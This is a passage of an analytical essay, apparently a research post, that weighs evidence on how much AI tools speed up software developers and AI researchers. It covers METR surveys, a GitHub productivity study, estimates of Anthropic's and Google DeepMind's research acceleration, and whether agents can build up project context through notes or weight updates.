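Hua's result doesn't contradict the pilot. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so a better model couldn't raise that share much. A pull request also counts the same whether it contains an hour's work or a week's. And Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's comparison, so the developers probably lost less by switching.

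### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked them one question about how much faster AI made their tasks and three about the value of their work. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

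The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR had expected value to be lower than speed, because AI makes many unimportant tasks quick to do. For example, a researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. Two of the value questions also got different answers because of their wording, although METR had designed them to give equivalent ones.

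Looking back, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 for March 2025. The median estimate was 2 for March 2026, and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. The 2025 estimate is doubtful because developers in METR's trial that spring believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, a speedup of 1.25, when it had actually slowed them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the similarity between the two estimates suggests that many respondents made the same mistake.

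METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know how often people overestimate. It also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which at least suggests that people believe their own answers. METR regards this as weak evidence, since respondents never had to pay. It recommends that AI companies run similar surveys of managers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people they manage.

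### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether faster coding leads to more finished software. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records of their work and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. It examines autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that the developer supervises as they work, and agents that work independently and submit a pull request.

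They matched each person who adopted a tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. A comparison with current non-users would have been less reliable, because many of them may have been using AI without leaving a public trace. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined factor |
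|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 1.3 |

The combined factor is the sum of the separate effects. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers experienced the full seventeenfold increase.

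People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, showed a 23% increase, some of which may be a real benefit. Even if timing explained all of it, most of the 109% increase from supervised agents would remain.

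The release figures are less certain than the commit figures. They cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. They also vary by product. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, but the estimates for supervised use of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's agent were close to zero.

Agents tend to use more lines than a person would for the same function, which may explain part of the drop from 17.3 for lines to 2.8 for commits. It is a less convincing explanation for the further drop to 1.3 for releases.

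Even released software may have little value. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen moderately, but total use of new apps had not increased.

These data are somewhat old, since the developers adopted their agents by December 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so later models may well have increased it further.

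### Context, review or slow adjustment

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the work of turning it into a product. Kwa infers a much higher elasticity for AI research, 0.5 or more, but for a different trade-off. The 0.25 estimate doesn't explain why people can't turn code into products faster.

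One possibility is that developers can't review code as fast as agents write it. If so, we would expect pull requests to wait. Hua sampled 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study and found that authors did 95% of the merges themselves, usually within half an hour of opening the request. Nobody else had approved 90% of them. Waiting for a colleague's approval therefore can't be holding back most of these developers, though it could still be a serious bottleneck in companies that require it. Developers may also have spent hours checking the code before they opened the request, which GitHub doesn't record.

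If missing context were the bottleneck, agents would produce plenty of code that only someone who knew the project could fit into it. Gains should then shrink more in projects with a long history than in new ones. Demirer and colleagues find that the least active developers increased their commits most after adopting supervised agents (217%, against 62% for the most active). Small starting numbers could easily explain this gap, since going from one commit a week to two is already a 100% increase, so the result is weak evidence that people who know their projects well gain less.

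People may also need time to reorganise their work. The increase in releases built up gradually after adoption, as one would expect if months pass between writing code and shipping it. A team that publishes a release every month may also keep that schedule and put more into each release, which would not show up in a count of releases. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that the findings reflect workflows from before AI. The article recommends making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages. Demirer expects AI to resolve many of the remaining bottlenecks, except in processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge, which is close to project context.

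Reorganising could make a very large difference. To keep their model simple, Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed. In a single stage with a delegable share β, unlimited AI output then raises total output by at most

(1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ))

With β = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, this limit is 1.7. It describes a researcher who keeps spending 8 hours a week on her own part and does nothing useful with the 32 hours she has saved. If she spends all 40 hours on her own part, the limit is five times as high, or 8.5, which is what the ceiling formula from the previous section gives. The same elasticity is therefore compatible with a small gain today and a much larger one once people have changed how they spend their time. (If developers had already moved their time to the later stages, the true elasticity would have to be even lower than 0.25 to explain so few extra releases.)

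Slow adjustment probably explains some of the pattern, and Hua's data make formal review an unlikely explanation for small public projects. The role of context is unknown because none of these data record what each developer knew about the project.

### An experiment that varies what people know

No study has yet isolated how much of a person's speedup depends on project context. METR's pilot used a task that required none, while its early-2025 trial included only developers who knew their repositories well. In the comparison between maintainers and contractors, the two groups differed in skill as well as context.

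The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standard set of 50 tasks, each taking about an hour, that people would complete with the latest agents. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. It also stresses the need to swap engineers around. Swapping matters because someone who repeats a task remembers what worked last time. An experiment on context would have to create that kind of advantage deliberately.

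An experiment could randomly assign each of 20 researchers to one of two projects. After eight weeks of work, everyone would receive tasks from both projects. Each person would be an insider on one project and a newcomer on the other, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. For a random half of the unfamiliar tasks, newcomers would also get a handover document written by the insiders. Everyone would use the same agents, and the experimenters would record active human time and count errors, including any caused by faults that the insiders had found while working on the project.

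If newcomers without the handover document did as well as insiders, context would hardly matter for delegated tasks. If they needed the document to do as well, context would matter but people could pass it on in writing. If they did worse even with the document, the insiders must have known something that they hadn't written down or that the newcomers failed to use. Giving the same document to agents working alone would show whether they use it better or worse than people do.

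A further step could separate the effects of context and review by having insiders and newcomers check the same finished results, some with planted errors. If both groups were slow, review would be a bottleneck regardless of context, but if only the newcomers were slow or missed the errors, the problem would be a lack of context. Repeating the tasks a few months later with the same agents would show how much people gain just by getting used to the new way of working.

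At $100 an hour, the eight weeks of preparation alone would cost $640,000, which may be why nobody has run such an experiment. An AI company could try a cheaper version whenever two researchers swap teams, because for a few weeks each of them knows the old project much better than the new one.

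## Estimated speedups for whole AI companies

If every researcher at an AI company worked 3.3 times as fast, the company's models would improve less than 3.3 times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and agents that write code don't supply more of it.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt gave a rough way to convert researcher uplift into progress speedup in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and had X times as much computing power for experiments, he reasons, research would go X times as fast. If only the people speed up, the gain is smaller. His guess is

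pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the researcher uplift across the company. Compute is the computing power available for experiments, relative to what the company would have had anyway. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. If compute stays at 1, doubling the pace of this progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour.

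Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall progress to this, and faster researchers don't speed up that third. To double overall progress, algorithmic progress therefore has to go 2.5 times as fast (two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2), which takes about 5.3 times the labour. Estimates of 3.5 and 5.3 times the labour may differ only because the first is for doubling algorithmic progress and the second is for doubling overall progress.

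Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. The choice makes a big difference:

| Labour exponent | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times |

With his preferred exponents, an uplift of 3.3 for every researcher would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast and overall progress 1.6 times as fast. An uplift of 5, the Amdahl ceiling in the running example, would make them 2.4 and 1.95 times as fast. So if researchers still had to do a fifth of the original work themselves, speeding them up could not alone quite double the company's overall rate of progress, however good its agents became.

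The labour figure has to be expressed as an equivalent speedup of the company's staff. An uplift of 4 means that the company would benefit as much from AI as from having staff who did four hours of work in every hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less. Greenblatt also warns against using the share of work that AI does, because people may spend a lot of time gaining the context they need to instruct the AI, and it is unclear how much of the work that time represents.

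### Anthropic's fourfold figure

Greenblatt was responding to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. In a survey Anthropic ran in March 2026, the median employee put their uplift at 4. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

Greenblatt thought a true uplift of 4 was very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believed that the estimates of employees who had thought carefully about the question were closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his conversion, an uplift of 4 would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy sets as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. An uplift of 1.55 would make it about 1.2 times as fast. If he came to believe the uplift was 4,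 he wrote, his median forecast for an AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Much of Greenblatt's complaint was that outsiders could not interpret the reported uplift of 4, because Anthropic had not published the survey question or said how long people spent answering it. Anthropic had also estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt thought it would take about 5, and he understood the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to imply about 8. The disagreement matters for safety because a company that thinks doubling progress requires an uplift of 40 will not be alarmed by an uplift of 10.

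METR (2026) made similar criticisms in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's July 2026 note starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of the substitution formula, where σ is 1, researchers keep spending half their time on coding, and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

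Other values of σ hardly change the answer:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is 0.5, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers move most of their coding time elsewhere. They still produce eight times as much code, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. When σ is 3, code substitutes easily for other work, so researchers code nearly all day, and AI only needs to have made each hour 4.2 times as productive to account for the same increase. Extra code is nearly worthless at low σ and becomes more valuable as σ rises, which roughly cancels the effect of the smaller coding speedup.

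The effects cancel because Kwa observes how much code people produced. If he had known only that AI made each hour of coding eight times as productive, the uplift would have ranged from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2. The cancellation is also partly luck, because the effects cancel best when output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that.

The estimate is far more sensitive to the share of time that coding used to take. At σ = 1, the uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

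An eightfold increase in code would be impossible if code and other work were needed in strictly fixed proportions (σ = 0). Even if coding took no time, researchers who now spend half the day on other work could only double that work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. One reader replied to Kwa that this limit holds only if nobody writes code they have no use for.

That assumption is doubtful, and so is the assumption that a line of code does as much as it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed issues both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When he models AI as speeding up routine code much more than critical code, the estimated uplift is 2.3 to 2.7 for the full eightfold increase, and 1.8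 to 2.1 after correcting for wordier code.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. At the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, code per person was already 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. He sees no sign that the newer models are much wordier.

Barely useful code is harder to correct for. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have done either by hand. One colleague, Nate Rush, objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to a factor of 2.5 and the argument fails. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost exactly what Greenblatt had guessed in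 April.

Kwa still settles on about 2.5 and notes that AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. By Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 2.83 would make algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have had a large researcher uplift and still been right to say in April that it was well short of doubling its progress.

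### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then studied Anthropic much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

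The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could say when it did so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume that seeing it would resolve the uncertainty.

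METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

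Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the factor falls to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the measured acceleration is larger than the real one.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the most recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

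METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% figure implies that AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but extra computing power for experiments could explain part of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which a language model wrote, summarises a post that makes this objection. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company gives them up to K times as much computing power. By Greenblatt's exponents, AI then deserves only 55% of the credit for that part of the speedup,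 and its share of the total falls from 80% to 44%. The main weakness of the argument is that a company gives up increasingly valuable uses of computing power as it takes more away from training and customers, so Anthropic may have given its researchers less than K times as much.

Whether to credit AI for computing power that it made worth using is partly a question of definition, but the answer affects how much more productive the researchers themselves must have become.

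Anthropic's estimates were already close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the risk report Anthropic published in August acknowledged a significant speedup, but one below 2x. A private version gave a central estimate just under 2x. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

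### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by a good deal more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Since the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain, she uses 2 to 3.
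2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods. This gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. To keep going at the new pace, researchers need an uplift that keeps growing. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift has to be about 10.

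To illustrate the third step, suppose that methods used to double in efficiency once a year, and that each doubling takes twice as much research effort as the last. A company could keep up this pace if the combined effort from its staff and computing power doubled every year. If AI now raises the pace to two doublings a year, effort has to quadruple every year. Hiring and new chips still only double it, so AI has to make up the difference. With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift AI needs to provide starts at 4 and rises to 8 after six months and 16 after a year.

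Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. They would think, read and talk ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. She calls the estimate very uncertain in both directions, but finds it lines up surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say they now get an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

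The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support. Staff who say 12 may be thinking of the tasks they now choose to do with AI, and people have overestimated such gains before. If Greenblatt was right in April, staff were then overstating their uplift by a factor of about 2.6, and the same correction would reduce 12 to less than 5. (He may have been too sceptical. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate.)

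The calculation also magnifies any error in METR's figure. This table applies Cotra's first two steps, using Greenblatt's assumption that training compute provides a third of overall progress:

| Overall progress, relative to the old rate | Improvement in methods, relative to the old rate | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.35 | 5.5 |
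| 3 | 4 | 16 |

METR would not be surprised by any of these speedups, but the uplift they imply varies by a factor of nearly eight. Every figure in the last column would be higher if easy ideas were being used up, and lower with extra computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had increased its experiment compute above the old trend by the same factor as its labour, the second step would not involve squaring, and an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough.

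### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

*Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report Google DeepMind published in October 2026, concludes that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the report's figure that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (about 75%) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and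 organisational investment.

The share of changes that AI mostly wrote doubled in five months without a visible change in the pace of progress. This is good evidence against a tenfold uplift at Google, but much weaker evidence against a small one. By Greenblatt's conversion, a 1.5-fold uplift would speed up overall progress by only about 17%, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index.

The 88% figure is the share of changes at Google that still involve a person, and it doesn't measure how much time people spend on them. Suppose each of those changes took a person a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and the other 12% took no time. Coding would then go about 11 times as fast. If each took half the original time instead, coding would go only 2.3 times as fast.

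In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's better models and faster releases. He did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

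The interview and the October report can both be right. Things may have changed in the weeks between them, and four releases in five weeks do not necessarily mean that capabilities are growing faster. AI could also be a major factor even if progress has not sped up, because it may be making up for ideas getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu gave no rate, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index.

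### What a tenfold uplift would mean for people who carry context

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift requires that at most a tenth of the original work stay at human speed. For the researcher in the running example, that would be 4 hours of a 40-hour week, but she spends 8 hours on her own thinking. The 4 hours would also have to cover the time she spends on her agents. If she kept 2 hours for thinking, she would have 2 hours to delegate the other 38 hours of work, or about 25 minutes of attention for each 8-hour task.

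Even the person who saved the most time in METR's study of its own staff fell short of this. He worked 11.6 times as fast on the tasks he gave to AI. At that rate, he could reach a tenfold overall speedup only if everything AI doesn't speed up had taken at most about 36 minutes of his old 40-hour week.

Cotra's figure is too high unless the human share of the work at Anthropic is very small, people have become much faster at their share, or other work can make up for it.

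The best public evidence for a small human share is that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports. If researchers' knowledge of their projects were about to hold Anthropic back, 15 interviews might well have revealed it. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered this one. One Anthropic researcher, whom Barlark quotes from METR's report, said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This suggests that coding now takes very little of people's time, but also that the human part of the work has become the limit. That part includes coming up with good ideas, which the researcher in the example needs her context to do.

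People may have become faster at their own part. In April, Anthropic said that its acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, but models have improved since then, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model chose experiments well on problems with quick feedback. Code per person rose from 5.8 to 8 times its old level in one quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 15 times by the last quarter of 2026, which by Kwa's method gives an uplift of 3.9 from coding. To reach 10 by the same method, AI would also have to make researchers about 6.6 times as fast at everything else, far more than any published measurement shows.

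More direct evidence that researchers substitute experiments for thought comes from an employee who, according to Barlark, told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Substitution would allow a tenfold uplift even if a fifth of the original work needed a person, but only if delegation took very little attention. Each 8-hour task could take about 10 minutes of a researcher's time if σ were 0.5, or 27 minutes if it were 1. Testing ten ideas instead of one also uses more computing power, unless the experiments are small. If Anthropic provided that power, the extra computing explains some of the faster progress, and the researchers' own uplift must be lower than Cotra's estimate of 10.

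The tenfold figure is probably too high. The public data are compatible with anything from a slight speedup to a very large one, and the staff reports are unreliable. An uplift of 3 to 5 would fit the trend in Kwa's code figures and, if experiment compute also grew, METR's central estimate. Up to a third of the original work could then remain at human speed with an uplift of 3, or up to a fifth with an uplift of 5, which would leave plenty of work for people who carry project context. A tenfold uplift remains possible, particularly because METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what it could publish.

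Anthropic could narrow the range without revealing research secrets by publishing how its researchers divide their time. Kwa points out that the share they now spend on coding would help estimate σ. Data on how many hours they spend briefing agents, checking results and deciding what to do next, and how much work results, would be more useful for the question of context.

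## Whether the barrier would be permanent or temporary

The ceiling of 5 in the running example holds only while agents cannot take over the researcher's own 8 hours. How long that lasts depends on how hard the context barrier is to overcome, and people who call it hard may mean quite different things.

### What a hard barrier could mean

Perhaps no AI will ever acquire and use project context as long-serving researchers do. Perhaps some AI could, but only with a method nobody has found yet, so larger and better-trained versions of today's models would keep failing. Or perhaps existing methods, such as longer context windows and better notes, will slowly wear the barrier down.

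If no AI can ever pass the barrier, the Amdahl ceiling stays near 5 permanently. If passing it requires a new method, the ceiling stays near 5 for an unknown number of years and then rises suddenly. If existing methods gradually overcome the barrier, the ceiling rises with every hour of work she can hand over.

Cutting her share from 8 hours to 6 raises the ceiling on her speedup by only a third, but cutting it from 2 hours to 1 doubles the ceiling, from 20x to 40x. Steady progress on memory could therefore look like very little for years and then like a breakthrough. Her actual speedup would rise more slowly than the ceiling because delegated work still takes attention.

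The claim that no AI could ever pass the barrier is the hardest to defend. People acquire project context with their brains, and nobody has identified a principle that would stop a machine from acquiring it too. Naur's argument that programmers cannot write down their theory of a program doesn't show that a machine couldn't. If he was right, documents alone are not enough, but his programmers acquired their theory by building the program, and a machine that learned from its work might do the same.

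Agents lack some context only because nobody lets them into the meetings and conversations where people settle questions. A company can give them access if its staff accept the loss of privacy.

### Four premises for a lasting ceiling

A fixed human share caps the speedup at any given moment, but this leaves open how long the share stays fixed. The case for a lasting ceiling needs four further premises:

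1. Agents cannot build up project context.
2. People must therefore supply it.
3. The attention this takes cannot fall below some minimum.
4. Nothing that people and agents achieve while working this way changes the first three premises.

Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the last believes the ceiling is real but temporary. Most of the public dispute is about whether agents can build up context, although a permanent ceiling depends just as much on the last premise.

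### Whether agents can build up project context

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that current models can't learn on the job, the ability that makes human workers valuable. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

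Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next small task will be different too. Nobody would build a separate training process for each task. A person learns each one from a few corrections, and according to Patel, people do a hundred such things every day.

He also finds evidence in AI companies' purchases of training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. These would be pointless, he argues, if models were soon going to learn on the job. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. His argument is at best evidence of what the companies expected in 2025 and doesn't establish what is possible.

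*Prosaic Continual Learning*, the essay that imagined a 500,000-token task leaving 1,000 tokens of notes, takes the opposite view. It proposes that after each task the agent write short notes that every later session loads automatically and detailed documentation that later sessions can look up. A newly released model would inherit both and start by shortening and correcting them. The essay concludes that for most practical purposes this can replace changes to the model itself.

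Such notes work only moderately well today. The essay's explanation is that, to write a good one, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not. This means separating what it learned in the session from what it already knew from training, and then predicting how the copy will react to the note.

Developers could train for this directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a fresh copy would attempt another task using those notes. The reward would depend on how well both did, with a penalty for length. Most later tasks would be similar to the first, but about one in ten would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay presents this as a sketch its author had not tested.

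Training agents to write notes for later tasks should work best when the next task follows soon and a program can score it. But a note about a particular run might not matter until three weeks later, and then only by preventing a mistake. To reward the agent for writing that note, developers would have to train it on long sequences of connected work, which would be expensive but not obviously impossible.

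Others hold that lasting learning requires changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed after release. On this view, larger context windows and better notes would give a model more information without changing how it interprets that information. Similarly, a student with an open textbook can look up any formula in it but still can't do what a physicist can after ten years in the field.

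Changing a model's weights during use is difficult because new training tends to damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting) and a day's work provides very little training data. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, has made a start by updating its model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. But such updates combine many users' sessions to improve one shared model, so they are unlikely to teach it about a fault in one team's data. Most teams also would not want their unpublished results in a shared model.

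The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. Project context consists largely of facts, which an agent can store in notes. The argument for weight updates is stronger for skills and ways of seeing a problem. The researcher's distrust of runs whose early progress looks unusually smooth falls between a fact and a skill. She could write it down once she noticed it, but an agent might need many examples to tell which runs were too smooth.

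If that is right, notes could gradually remove much of the barrier, though a smaller part might require a new method.

### How much text a project produces

Suppose a project generates 40,000 tokens of relevant text a day, or about two and a quarter hours of reading at 5 tokens a second. It would generate 1.2 million tokens in a 30-day month and 43.8 million in three years. A context window of 1 million tokens, the size assumed in the essay, would overflow before the end of the first month. Holding three years of text would take a window about 44 times as big, or between five and six doublings.

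Few people would want to keep all of it in the window, and the essay's numbers are much smaller. If each task needs 500,000 tokens of working space, a 1-million-token window has 500,000 left for notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill that space in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would last 500 days. Three years of notes at the lower rate would take 1.1 million tokens, so the agent would have to compress them to about half their length or move some into the documentation. The essay predicts that a new model will arrive about every 50 days and be better at both.

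Storage limits are a weak reason to expect a permanent barrier. The essay's ten daily tasks involve 5 million tokens of material and leave 10,000 tokens of notes, so the agent keeps one token in 500. The rest can be stored on disk for almost nothing, as long as the agent retrieves it when needed.

A model can also make poor use of text that is already in its window. A commenter on the essay describes a method that gives the model a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of having it read the text directly. The model can then search for keywords, print short passages and call copies of itself to read individual chunks. In tests, this improved results even on texts that would have fitted into the window, which should not have happened if models used everything in their windows equally well. For one model, the median cost was about the same as reading the text directly,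 but the method took several times as long.

This result supports both sides. It shows that a larger context window alone would leave much of the problem unsolved, but also that better tools can improve the same model's performance without any new kind of learning.

Keyword searches work when the agent knows what it is looking for. An agent fitting a curve might search the notes for "curve" or "model size" and miss a note that a data loader repeated documents during run 14. Some insights also require linking two facts for the first time. A project with 1,000 recorded facts has 499,500 pairs, and the researcher's explanation may depend on one of them, such as an odd fluctuation in week three and a change of settings in week nine. She may notice the link because the second fact reminds her of the first, whereas an agent that retrieves one fact at a time has to guess that the other exists.

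An agent could partly make up for this because it reads so fast. It could read the whole record before every important decision, or have several copies look for contradictions. At one minute per week of project history, a three-year record would take about two and a half hours to read, which is feasible before a large training run but wasteful before every small analysis.

### Whether people supply context or judgement

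Suppose agents remembered everything about the project. People would still have to make the decisions if agents remembered the facts but judged them badly.

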